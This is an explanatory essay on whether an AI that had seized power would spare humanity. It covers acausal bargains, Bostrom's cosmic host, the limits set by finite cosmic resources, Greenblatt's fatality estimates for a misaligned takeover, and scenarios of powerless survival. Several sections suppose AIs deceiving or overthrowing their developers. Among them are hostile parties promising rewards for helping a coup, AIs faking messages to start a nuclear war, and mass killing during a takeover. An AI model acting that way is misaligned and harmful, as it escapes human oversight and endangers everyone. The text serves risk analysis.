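An agent that uses ordinary causal reasoning considers only what its actions will bring about, so it has no reason to honour a bargain with someone it can't affect. Yudkowsky and Soares have proposed an alternative, functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding what every instance of its reasoning will do. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report on their paper, explains why the theory has struggled to win over academic philosophers and why the referee thinks it is wrong.

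An AI might adopt an acausal decision theory even if philosophers don't, but nothing guarantees it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents who reason acausally won't necessarily acquire more resources than others, so competition need not favour them. Matolcsi's best reason to keep the simulations in his plan is that an AI that reasons only causally could still accept the offer, because if it is in a simulation, its mercy causes the reward.

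### Norms among the powerful

Bostrom considers a more general form of outside influence, from a "cosmic host" made up of whichever beings' preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists because it could arise in several independent ways. For example, we might be in a simulation, which would need a simulator, or the universe might be so large that it contains advanced civilisations somewhere.

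The host could influence places it can't reach. It might do something in its own region that the ruler wants, but only if it predicts that the ruler will behave well. Its members might also develop shared norms, by meeting or by predicting one another, much as countries developed the Geneva Conventions. Bostrom thinks a new superintelligence would have reason to respect these norms, partly out of self-interest and partly out of something like good manners. He suggests that if everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it.

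The ruler would then be a newcomer among stronger beings, and a norm against destroying weaker civilisations would protect it too. But Bostrom doesn't claim that the norms include this one, and he warns that caring only about humans and other life on Earth might itself be objectionable. How the host counted votes would matter a great deal. Humans might matter if every civilisation had one vote, but if votes were proportional to energy use, a ruler using the Sun's whole output would have more than ten trillion times as many votes as the remaining humans, even if they used as much energy as humanity does today.

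Bostrom notes that some of a ruler's self-interested reasons may depend on uncertainty, so a better-informed ruler might lose them. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the cosmic host idea relies on poorly supported assumptions, including that aliens are rational and want to expand, and that advanced minds think alike. A longer 2026 version adds that host civilisations may have very different preferences, though Bostrom treats these as overlapping enough to discuss as one. If they don't overlap, the ruler has no single set of norms to obey.

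### If somebody wants humans harmed

Any method of rewarding an AI for treating humans well could also be used to reward it for harming them. Redwood Research argued in February 2026 that reward-seeking AIs might respond to promises from parties far outside their developers' control. A hostile country could promise to reward an AI later, or to simulate it, depending on whether it had helped to overthrow its developers. An AI that had already taken power could make the same kind of promise. Redwood finds it worryingly likely that reward-seeking AIs could be influenced this way.

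Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 1% chance that friends of humanity exist who would offer it one part in ten million to spare us. Its expected gain from sparing us is one part in a billion, about 60 times what it would lose from a month's delay. Suppose it also thinks there is a 0.1% chance that an enemy exists who would offer one part in a million for our deaths. The expected gains are then equal, and the loss from delay makes killing us the better choice for the ruler.

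| What each side needs | Payment for mercy | Payment for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody who would pay | Beings who would miss humans in particular | Beings who hate humans, or who want to extort those who would miss them |
| A large enough payment | More than the loss from protecting the Earth | For death, very little unless others are paying for mercy; for lasting suffering, more than people's upkeep |
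| A reason for the payer to go through with it | Concern that outlasts other uses for the planets | Hatred, or a belief that carrying out threats makes later ones work |

Redwood Research can't see why anyone would care about killing a powerless group of humans for its own sake, and this is the main reason to expect more offers to spare humans than to harm them. It names threats as the exception, and these would probably lead to something worse than death. Threats are troubling because the more friends humans have elsewhere, the more somebody could demand from those friends by threatening to hurt us.

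The usual defence is for the friends never to give in, so that anyone who can predict this gains nothing by threatening them. This works only if the friends hold firm and the threatener predicts that correctly. For this reason, one commenter urged Matolcsi not to commit to his scheme yet, and instead to think it over carefully after superintelligence arrives. Matolcsi agreed that he shouldn't make a blanket commitment while nobody knows how to deal with blackmail, but he worried that once he was out of danger, he would think it over carefully and decide to keep the planets.

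## Whether finite resources would eventually force a conflict

Sparing humans at first means giving up only a tiny share of the ruler's resources, so even slight concern for them could be enough. A pessimist can reply that the loss won't stay tiny. The reachable universe holds a fixed amount of matter and energy, so a ruler that always wants more will eventually have used everything except the reserve it set aside for humans. That reserve will then be all that is left to take, and slight concern may no longer protect it.

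Finite resources would eventually force a conflict only if people's needs were large enough or lasted long enough to matter, and the ruler wanted the last of its resources more than it had wanted the first.

### Eight billion people for five billion years

Suppose the population stays at eight billion and each person lives on the 100 watts a body needs. Over five billion years, about as long as the Sun will go on burning hydrogen in its core, they would use

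8 × 10⁹ × 100 W × 1.6 × 10¹⁷ s ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁹ J

The Sun gives off that much energy in about five and a half minutes. Supplying people with as much energy as they use today would take about two hours of the Sun's output, and leaving the Earth all its natural sunlight for the whole period would take a little over two years of it.

Growth changes the result completely. If the population grew by 1% a year, human bodies alone would need the Sun's whole output after

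ln(4 × 10²⁶ / 8 × 10¹¹) / ln(1.01) ≈ 3,400 years

About 2,500 years later they would need a galaxy of 100 billion Suns, and 2,400 years after that, all 20 billion reachable galaxies. In the full 8,300 years, light would travel less than a tenth of the way across the Milky Way.

Faster ships would not help for long. If the frontier moves outward at a steady speed v, the territory after t years is (4/3)π(vt)³, which grows by a fraction of about 3/t each year. After 300 years, that rate falls below the population's growth rate of 1%, whatever v is.

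*Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (von Hoerner, 1975) argued that settling other worlds could not solve the problem of population growth, even with perfect technology. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) redid von Hoerner's calculation with newer data. If the population grew by 0.87% to 1.23% a year and people filled each suitable planet as they reached it, the frontier of settlement would have to move at the speed of light within 800 to 1,400 years. By then people would occupy roughly 100,000 worlds within about 330 light years of Earth.

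### Limits that even a kind ruler would face

No ruler, however devoted to people's welfare, could therefore sustain exponential growth in the human population forever. People who governed themselves would face the same limit, so a cap on births would not by itself be evidence of ill will.

On a protected Earth the limit would arrive much sooner. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that farming all the land at present yields would feed about 180 billion people on a vegetarian diet with no waste. The population would reach that number in about 310 years if it grew 1% a year. If yields kept rising as they have since 1950, the land could feed 400 billion, but that would delay the limit by only 80 years. A ruler could make food in factories instead, but power use would still heat the planet. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts from sources other than sunlight would warm it by about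 12 °C, roughly the most that people could endure. Power use would have to grow more than 1,000-fold to reach that level, which would take about 700 years at 1% a year.

The human population may stop growing without anyone ordering it to. Von Hoerner extended the historical trend and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026, but growth has slowed since he wrote, and most forecasts that Mullan and Haqq-Misra cite show the population peaking at 10 to 20 billion. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) adds that a slowly growing humanity could still settle space.

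Small groups that keep growing are harder to plan for. If one person in a million belonged to a group that grew by 1% a year while the rest of the population stayed the same size, that group would make up half of humanity in about 1,400 years. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) point out in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that evolution favours people who respond to plenty by having larger families, and that uploads could copy themselves so fast that they fell into poverty almost immediately. They suggest that anyone who wants to create a new mind should first set aside enough to support it. A society could also allow some births without this funding, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy. In a reserve of fixed size, the economy would eventually stop growing, and these unfunded births could then only replace deaths.

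Even a constant population would eventually exhaust a fixed reserve, though a star of the Sun's mass, converted entirely into energy, would feed eight billion people for about 7 × 10²⁷ years. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes how, after the stars had died and as black holes evaporated, a tiny share of the universe would keep shrinking until the civilisation living on it had to shrink or stop. Long before that, no human could grow into a mind as capable as the ruling AIs, because such a mind would need more matter than humans had.

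### Whether the last star is worth more than the first

Suppose a ruler values every star equally, regardless of when it uses the star, and the humans' reserve is one star. Taking the reserve would add one star to the ruler's total, whether on the first day or on the last, when nothing else remained. If the ruler preferred living humans to one more star at the beginning, it would have no new reason to take the star at the end.

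The pessimist's argument also fails for a ruler whose wants can be fully met. Bostrom and colleagues call such values resource-satiable. If everything the ruler wanted took half of the reachable universe, it would never have a use for the other half. But some wants that look modest require unlimited resources, such as keeping one small machine running for ever, which takes little in any one century.

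The pessimist is right about a ruler that judges every gain in proportion to what it has left, so that doubling its remaining stock is always worth the same to it. Let s be the reserve as a share of all remaining resources, including the reserve itself. Taking it is then worth

ln(1 / (1 − s))

which is almost equal to s when s is small. A ruler that gave humans a weight of one millionth on this scale would leave a one-star reserve alone while it had more than a million stars, and take it when it had fewer.

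An example from Bostrom and colleagues shows the same reversal when run backwards. A planner cares mostly about people who like meat and a little about animals. She allows factory farming while her country is poor and discourages it once the country is rich enough. If the country became poor again, she would presumably let the farms reopen. A ruler with her priorities could avoid this by deciding at the outset how to divide all resources for all time, because the reserve would be a tiny part of that plan. It would then have to keep to the plan.

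A ruler that wanted to exist for as long as possible would use less energy as supplies fell, so each joule would keep it running for longer. Feeding eight billion people for a year takes 2.5 × 10¹⁹ joules. A ruler using the Sun's whole output would use that much energy in about 65 nanoseconds, but one that had shrunk to a core running on a gigawatt could run on it for 800 years. If survival outweighed everything else, this ruler would have refused to feed people from the start. Scarcity would turn it against them only if it valued both its own survival and their welfare, and let the balance between the two shift as energy ran low.

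| What the ruler values | Gain from taking the reserve while galaxies remain | Gain when little else is left |
|---|---|---|
| Every star equally | One star | One star |
| A goal it can complete with resources to spare | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gains in proportion to what it has left | Almost nothing | A great deal |
| Its own survival for as long as possible | Nanoseconds for each year of human food | Centuries for each year of human food |

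### An ageing Sun, or one taken apart

If the reserve left to humans were only the Earth and its natural sunlight, it would become uninhabitable long before the galaxies ran out of resources, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) estimates that the Earth has about one billion more habitable years and describes engineering that could extend that period.

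One method is star lifting, which means heating a patch of the Sun's surface until gas escapes. A lighter Sun burns more slowly. In Harry's simulation, removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kg of gas a year would keep the Earth within the Sun's habitable zone for another 9.2 billion years, compared with 1.7 billion without it. His figure of one billion years uses a stricter test of habitability. Star lifting at this rate would use about 1% of the Sun's output. That is some 20 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but very little for a ruler with billions of galaxies.

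The results depend on how quickly the gas is removed. Harry models removal at a constant rate, which lengthens the Sun's hydrogen-burning life by only 0.4 billion years. *Lazarus Stars* (2022) adjusts the rate to keep the sunlight reaching the Earth steady, which adds 10 billion years, or 6 billion if the Earth's orbit changes as the Sun loses mass.

Harry's other proposal is to replace the Sun. A giant shade would block its light, and fusion reactors floating in the atmospheres of the gas giants would beam artificial sunlight to Earth. He estimates that these planets hold enough fuel for 9.1 million billion years. But if the shade failed, the biosphere would die within hours. People would depend on the ruler's maintenance every day, which would make it hard for them to have any say.

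The ruler might want the Sun for itself. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts that within 10,000 years advanced AI will have turned at least half of the Sun's mass and energy into computers and other machines. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and the energy in a kilogram of matter limits how much computing it can do. According to the essay, competing powers would dismantle the Sun to avoid falling behind, and a ruler without rivals would be more reluctant to do something so hard to reverse but would probably go ahead anyway, because it could later convert the machines into other machines. This argument does not account for anyone who would need sunlight in the meantime.

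The Sun makes up about three parts in 10²¹, by mass, of the usable matter within the ruler's reach. Delaying expansion by a month would lose the ruler about five billion times as much matter, so it would give up almost nothing by leaving the Sun alone for good. It would want the Sun because it is close, which matters most before its probes have arrived anywhere else. The fight over the Sun would therefore come early, when the ruler was short of time but had plenty of matter within reach. A ruler with minimal concern for people might compromise by taking the Sun and leaving them the fuel in the gas giants, which comes to about 0.02% of the Sun's mass.

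### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that an advanced civilisation would gather its resources and then do almost nothing for over a trillion years. They call this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer. Erasing one bit of information takes energy of at least

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. The faint radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to its lowest possible level, around 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and a joule will then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does today. On this reckoning, the mass of the Earth alone could eventually power more computing than burning the whole observable universe would now. A ruler that ran as software could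 pause itself and not notice the wait.

A ruler that slept to save its resources for later might give people a long peace. It could let the Sun shine, because a star loses only about 0.07% of its mass as light over its lifetime. But Sandberg and colleagues expect a sleeping civilization to leave machines on guard against anyone who might waste its resources, for example by banning the launch of self-copying probes, so humans would be safe at home but unable to leave.

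The trouble would start when the ruler woke. In the version that Sandberg and colleagues consider more realistic, a civilisation spread across a whole supercluster of galaxies runs on about 10 billion watts, as much as a large power station, for 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years. Eight billion human bodies use 80 times as much. Uploads could slow down along with the ruler, but bodies have to stay at 37 °C. This is the strongest argument for expecting a conflict, because feeding those people for the ruler's whole lifetime would take 80 times its entire stock of energy.

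Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the ruler would have no reason to sleep. The calculation above assumes that the disorder computers produce can go only into the background radiation, but at present the universe has many other places to put it. Wherever hot and cold matter exist together, an engine can run on the temperature difference, use the work to erase bits, and push the disorder into the colder matter. The number of bits it can erase this way depends on how far the matter is from a uniform temperature, and waiting doesn't increase that number.

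Waiting pays only after the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it all to one temperature. In their model, matter at temperature T_R in surroundings at temperature T can then power a number of erasures proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

This is 6.7 when the matter is at ten times the temperature of its surroundings and 992 when it is at a thousand times. A ruler that kept using the temperature difference as it grew would get almost nothing from the later cooling.

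The reply by Bennett and colleagues seems right about the universe as it is now, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that critics have also objected that a sleeping civilisation would miss opportunities. But the reply is less comforting for humans, because it concludes that the cooling of space gives a civilisation an additional reason to seize matter, even cold and inert matter, which it could build into insulated containers. A ruler that accepted this would have a use for every rock in the solar system and no reason to delay collecting them.

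Neither theory makes the reserve a larger share of the whole. If energy will do 10³⁰ times as much computing later, the ruler's own stock and the energy it gives to humans both become 10³⁰ times as valuable. A ruler that values computing linearly would still give up the same tiny fraction.

### Rivals at the border

A singleton might eventually meet another civilisation as strong as itself. On Earth, any pause would be ruinous against a rival whose factories double every month, but a race across space is different. Sandberg and colleagues imagine two civilisations that have both reached the limits of technology and are expanding as spheres at the same speed. Each could bring roughly equal resources to the place where they met. The two might fight, settle on a border, or join together if their goals were compatible. If both wanted only resources, each could threaten to destroy whatever the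 other tried to capture, so invasion would gain nothing. Sandberg and colleagues add that a civilisation might still attack for other reasons, such as to stop its neighbour from creating a great deal of suffering.

The Earth would hardly matter in such a contest. Suppose the ruler's borders with aliens lie 100 million light years away in every direction, and everybody expands at close to the speed of light. If the ruler had started expanding a month late to protect the Earth, each border would be about half a light month closer, and the ruler would have lost about one part in 800 million of its territory. That is about 75 times the loss without rivals, but a ruler that gave humans a weight of one millionth would still accept it, because that weight is 800 times the fraction lost. Stripping the Earth for supplies once a war began would not help either, because they would take at least 100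 million years to reach the front.

### How long a promise could last

The ruler's goodwill would have to last a very long time before resources became scarce. Suppose there is a fixed chance λ each year that the ruler stops caring about humans. Its concern then lasts for t years with probability e^(−λt). If λ is one in a million, the concern has an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years. For an even chance of lasting five billion years, λ would have to be below about 1.4 in ten billion. Any constant risk would eventually end the concern, and even a small one would probably do so long before the stars went out.

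A ruler could protect its promise by making the risk fall over time. Sandberg and colleagues cite a proof that a system which adds backup copies very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of its age, has some chance of lasting for ever. For example, divide the future into equal ages. Suppose each copy of the ruler's instructions has a one in ten chance of failing in any age, independently of the others, and that the surviving copies repair the rest before the next age begins. If the ruler keeps 2 log₁₀ n copies in age n, rounded up, the chance of losing all of them in that age is at most 1/n². The chance of never losing them, from the second age onwards, is then at least

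(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2

By the millionth age the ruler would need only 12 copies.

Backups protect against cosmic rays and worn-out parts, but not against all the copies reasoning their way to the same change of mind, or the ruler deciding to rewrite every one of them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a slight concern for humanity would persist indefinitely if the AIs could prevent unintended drift in their own values and those of all their descendants. That would be hard for a ruler spread over many galaxies. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) observes that settlers sent to gather resources for a distant home would have to preserve its values very precisely over cosmic time, while settlement could continue even if those values drifted. Whoever governed a colony a billion years later might therefore not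 honor a promise made on Earth.

Bostrom and colleagues think a more stable social order or reliable ways of making commitments may become feasible, which could give early decisions predictable effects in the very long run. A human ruler could use such methods to bind himself and his heirs, for example by building guardians that would protect the population and refuse any order to stand down. This would mean giving up some of his power, and Herd expects most rulers to prefer their freedom.

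The expansion of space could keep a ruler from breaking a promise of independence, even if it lost its goodwill towards humans. In roughly 100 billion years, expansion will have carried clusters of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. Sandberg and colleagues remark that civilisations wanting safety from invaders would value these growing distances. If a ruler settled people in a remote cluster and left no guards there, it would eventually be unable to take the cluster back. A cluster of 1,000 galaxies is one part in 20 million of those within reach, so even a ruler that gave humans a weight of one millionth could justify the gift, and the people who lived there would decide their own future. Until the clusters separated, though, the ruler could still reach the settlers, and if it saw them as possible rivals, it would probably send guards along.

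## How many might survive, and in what condition

A few researchers have estimated how many people would die if AIs took over. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, in the Redwood Research notes on fatalities, is the most detailed. He guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone, and that on average it would kill about 50% of the people now alive. The 50% figure is an average over outcomes that range from almost everyone surviving to no one surviving.

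Both figures assume that a takeover happens. Greenblatt uses "takeover" to mean that AIs act egregiously against their developers' intentions, answer to no human group, and seize effectively all power rather than gaining it through deals they honour. His estimate therefore covers rule by one AI or several together, but not by a human with an obedient superintelligence.

### Greenblatt's arithmetic

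Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion would kill everybody if the ruling AIs had no motive to prevent it. He puts the chance that they have at least a small motive at about 85%, counting both their own concern for people and rewards that others might offer. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive fails, because the AIs are impatient, are racing one another, or never get round to acting on it. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is

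0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about 70%.

Two adjustments raise this slightly. Greenblatt sees a 30% chance that the AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources for humans, which would overcome most of the reasons for failure. He therefore cuts the failure rate to 15%, and an 85% chance of a motive to spare people times an 85% chance of success is 72%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. He ends with a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone, which equals his chance that the AIs have no motive to spare anybody. On average, industry kills about 30% of people.

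Greenblatt guesses that if industry doesn't wipe out humanity, the takeover itself would kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Active hostility adds less to the risk of death. Humans are prominent in the data that AIs learn from, so an AI might end up with strong and peculiar preferences about them. For example, it might rewire everyone's brain to approve of it, which Greenblatt counts as death. He estimates an 8% chance that hostility kills many people, including a 4% chance that it kills everyone.

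If the three causes are independent, humanity escapes extinction with probability

0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.775

which leaves a 22.5% chance of extinction. Greenblatt rounds it to 25%. He says that about 35% of people die in the futures without extinction, and his other figures roughly support this. In those futures, industry kills about 16% of people, the takeover about 21% and hostility perhaps 3%, so about 64% live through all three. The average share killed is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

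People who survive the takeover have better odds than this. Industry and hostility together would kill about a third of them on average, if we ignore the possibility that an AI that killed few people while taking power is also likely to be kinder afterwards.

### If the motive is much less likely

One reader of the notes found the argument's structure reasonable but put the chance that the AI would show humans even a little concern at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader gave 1% to preferences left over from training, 1% to bargains with humans in other branches of reality, and 5 to 10% to trade with aliens. The reader put the figure for training so low because developers who had managed to make an AI care about real people would probably have prevented the takeover too. Any concern that survived would nearly always be for something that takes fewer resources, such as crude simulated humans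 who constantly praise the AI.

Replacing 85% with these figures greatly changes the estimated chance of extinction. Let m be the chance that a small motive exists. If everyone dies when there is no such motive, and the other two causes stay as they were, the chance of extinction is about 1 − 0.912m.

| Chance of a small motive (m) | Motive exists and is enough | Extinction | Average share of people killed |
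|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 68% | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 54% | 70% |
| 35% | 28% | 68% | 79% |
| 15% | 12% | 86% | 91% |
| 10% | 8% | 91% | 94% |

The figures at the bottom of the table are slight overestimates because they leave out AIs that are in no hurry to expand. The last two rows would also have to include Greenblatt's 30% chance of a large motive, since an AI that cares a lot also cares at least a little.

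The middle rows matter because Greenblatt's own 85% relies heavily on trade. In the discussion beneath the Redwood Research notes, he put the chance that AIs care enough by themselves at about 35%, and the chance that trade would give them a reason at about 75%. Together these make 84% if they are independent. But he attached conditions to the 75%: the AIs must care about trading with agents they can't contact, and nobody must offer more for a different outcome. Someone who accepts his view of AI motives but expects nothing from aliens or simulators should use the 35% row, where extinction is twice as likely as survival. (Greenblatt gave slight kindness about 50% in another comment, so even his own figure moves around.)

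Another commenter objected to the 20% failure rate, arguing that a slight preference for saving humans would normally achieve nothing and that Greenblatt had assumed the opposite default. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents eats only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Greenblatt replied that he only calls something a small motive if the AI would really give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for it. On that definition, the objection applies to the 85% and not the 20%. It is still a good objection, because an AI that merely preferred a world with humans in it would not count towards the 85%.

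Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industry would kill most people to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count.

### Killing on the way to power

How many people the takeover kills depends largely on how far ahead the AI is. An AI only a little more capable than humanity as a whole faces the risk that people will launch missiles, sabotage its machines or build a competitor. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano adds that a weak AI might make threats and carry them out to force people to back down. A far stronger AI could take control without harming many people.

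Failed takeover attempts could kill many people before any AI succeeds. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from a pandemic.

Greenblatt keeps his estimate of deaths fairly low partly because human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population. Several commenters rejected the comparison, arguing that people who stage coups want a country to govern and fear foreign sanctions, whereas an AI with enough robots needs neither subjects nor trading partners. Greenblatt answered that rulers whose wealth comes from minerals don't need many citizens either. But those rulers do need foreign buyers, so the commenters' argument is stronger.

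His other argument is stronger. An AI that gains influence gradually has reason to avoid mass killing, which would make its prospects less predictable and provoke a determined response. By the time it could kill everyone without much risk to itself, it might have little need to. He also asks how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%.

One commenter feared that an AI would start a nuclear war by faking human messages, then rebuild with its surviving robots. Greenblatt guesses that even a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. A human who used an obedient superintelligence to seize a country would be more like an ordinary coup leader, and might want most of the population alive.

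### Other people's numbers

The best-known estimates answer different questions, so they can't simply be lined up from hopeful to hopeless.

| Who | Estimate | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 25% chance of extinction; half of people killed on average | Misaligned AIs seize effectively all power |
| Christiano | About a 50% chance that billions die | An AI takeover |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction nearly certain | Somebody builds a superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it care about people |
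| Matthew Barnett | About a 5% chance that misaligned AI directly causes extinction | AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution arrives this century, whether or not it takes over |

Christiano's 50% is the chance of an event, while Greenblatt's 50% is an average death toll. Another participant in the discussion with Christiano gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone in that case, which implies a one-in-three chance of extinction if a takeover happens. The same person later wrote that both outcomes seemed notably less likely.

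Soares's near-certainty partly reflects what he counts as death. If an AI replaced humanity with an optimised imitation, he would say it had killed us. He thinks people might get a computer made from an asteroid, a place in an alien zoo or even a star. He has not tried hard to work out which is most likely, because he cares more about what happens to the rest of the universe.

The two figures are compatible, even though Barnett, who works at the AI start-up Mechanize, seems far more optimistic than Greenblatt. If the chance of a takeover were 20% and a takeover caused extinction 25% of the time, the overall chance of extinction would be 5%.

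Barnett is optimistic for a different reason. He expects AIs and humans to negotiate, because war usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. Rational parties fight mainly when they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other's promises, or want something they can't divide, and he sees no good reason to expect these problems between humans and AIs. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that the first two problems are especially likely. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or interpret how it works, and the two sides would analyse the same information differently.

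Goldstein is writing about AIs with broadly human abilities, and Barnett's argument also fits best while AIs are at that level. In a negotiation, humans could demand at most as much as the AI would lose in defeating them. A singleton has already won, so that limit is close to zero, and the remaining humans could not bargain with it for a planet.

All of these numbers are judgements, because nobody has observed a takeover and no experiment measures the chance that a superintelligence would spare people. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and he sets aside the possibility that our world is a simulation. He doubts that moving from 25% to 90% expected deaths should change what most people do about AI. Christiano likewise thinks the danger is unacceptable at 10%, 50% or 90%. One commenter on the notes wondered whether we know enough to give a number at all.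 The arithmetic is still useful because it shows which belief the result depends on most. Removing Greenblatt's 20% failure rate would raise the 68% only to 85%, while replacing his 85% with 15% would lower it to 12%.

### Five ways to be a survivor

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In "conquerors", AIs get rid of humanity by a method we don't understand. In "descendants", AIs replace people gently enough that people regard them as worthy children. This table lists two of the futures with survivors alongside the shelter, the uploads and the preserved Earth.

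| Situation | Who lives | How they live | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed shelter | Those the ruler gathers in time | Safely, without a natural world | At most, how to run the shelter |
| Consensual uploads | People whose emulations the ruler keeps running | Perhaps far better than a body would allow | Their own surroundings, if the ruler leaves them alone |
| Preserved Earth | Whoever survived the takeover | Much as now, or better | Their own affairs on one planet |
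| Benevolent dictator | Everybody | In comfort, under strict rules that most people welcome | Local laws, but not the main rules |
| Zookeeper | Some people | As exhibits, lamenting their fate | Nothing |

Shelters could be spacious. If each of eight billion people had 100 square metres in buildings a hundred storeys high, the buildings would cover about 8,000 square kilometres, roughly five times the area of Greater London. Supplying food, water and air would take more space. In the discussion beneath the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt suggests that an AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then move people in, pausing where pollution would otherwise kill them, before continuing to expand. People the ruler failed to find in time would die outside the shelters.

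Uploading would take about as long as moving people into shelters, because the AI would still have to find and scan everyone. Getting their consent would be harder. An AI might offer people a choice between death, a plain life in a shelter, and life as an upload with a thousand times the wealth. Most might choose to be uploaded, but one commenter called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best", since the AI would have created the situation they were choosing in. Another pointed out that many religious people expect their souls to continue after death, and would rather die an ordinary death than exist as software that an AI might sell to aliens.

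The AI might also scan people and store the uploads without running them until a buyer came along. Greenblatt agrees that an upload that never runs is dead. But he expects that an AI with any motive to run the uploads would do so, because running some of them would take so few resources.

Tegmark's benevolent dictator would give people the most comfortable life in the table. This AI works out what human flourishing involves and divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life, including one for the pious and one for pleasure. It abolishes disease, poverty and crime. It forbids people everywhere to hurt one another, make weapons, evade surveillance or build a rival superintelligence. People have no part in shaping humanity's future, and some are still unhappy, perhaps because they want more children than the AI allows, resent being watched or find their lives hollow.

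The zookeeper might feed people just as well, but it keeps only some of them, for its own purposes, and they know it.

Tegmark's "protector god" is an AI that makes people as happy as it can while intervening only in ways that preserve their feeling of control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. Its subjects would wrongly believe that they ran their own affairs. His "enslaved god" is a superintelligence that obeys humans, and he says that its wealth and technology could serve good or bad ends depending on who controls it.

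### Comfort without power as the normal case

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that most of the danger lies in outcomes between extinction and a future that humans control. He expects the survivors to live about as well as their small share of resources allows.

His argument starts with how people treat animals. We let species die out when protecting them is expensive, when nobody notices their decline, or when they damage something we care about. We make farm animals suffer as a side effect of producing meat. A superintelligence with no use for humans would have no such reason to hurt them, and it could keep them safe and harmless using a small part of the resources it had already allotted to them.

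Nesov accepts that this requires the AIs to care about humanity a little. He compares that concern to what we might feel for an imaginary civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't let it die out if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk.

A ruler that had decided to keep people would have little reason to care for them badly. Medicine, housing, education and good government would take only a modest amount of matter, and a superintelligence would have plenty of the skill they require. Permanent disempowerment is the one harm the ruler couldn't remove without a real sacrifice, because humans would need a large share of matter to grow into its equals.

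Asked for numbers, Nesov gave about 20% to extinction, about 2% to a future in which humanity gets a significant part of the universe, and perhaps 1% to futures that distort humanity in ways people would have rejected on reflection. The remaining 77% or so goes to futures in which people live comfortably but have no power. These estimates apply if AI development continues as it is now. He doesn't assume that AIs take power by force, since people might hand over control gradually.

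The 77% is less reassuring for people now alive than it sounds. Nesov defines the future of humanity as whatever develops out of present civilisation, and he would not call it extinction if an AI let everyone die and restarted the species later. Greenblatt would call it extinction, because he does not count humans an AI recreates later unless they are continuations of people now living.

Critics in the essay's comments objected that humans have been bad at sparing what stands in their way, citing indigenous peoples and extinct species. Nesov and others answered that people do spend something on endangered species and historical relics, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be plenty. This answer works for a ruler as secure as the one Nesov imagines, but settlers competing for land were not that secure.

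Nesov also asks what people would lose by getting their small share soon. If humanity waited a thousand years to build superintelligence and then did it well, it could have most of the reachable universe. Nearly all the serious risks in the meantime would be of its own making, and he argues that a civilisation able to enforce such a pause could probably manage those too. But someone who is ill now would have little to gain from waiting that long.

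### At another's mercy

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom explains how a ruler could treat people badly even while keeping them healthy, safe and entertained. Pettit argues that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the weaker party's interests, as the weaker party sees them. So a person can be unfree even if nobody ever interferes with them. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose, so that it goes where it likes, but only as long as the rider doesn't mind.

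Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a superintelligence that wishes us well. He begins with a remark that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky made in 1970, that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow answers that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He then considers ways in which a kind AI might escape the charge:

- It might interfere only for our own good. But a benevolent dictator is still a dictator if his subjects have no way to contest what he does.
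- It might ask what we want and carry it out. This would be closer to a government, but citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.
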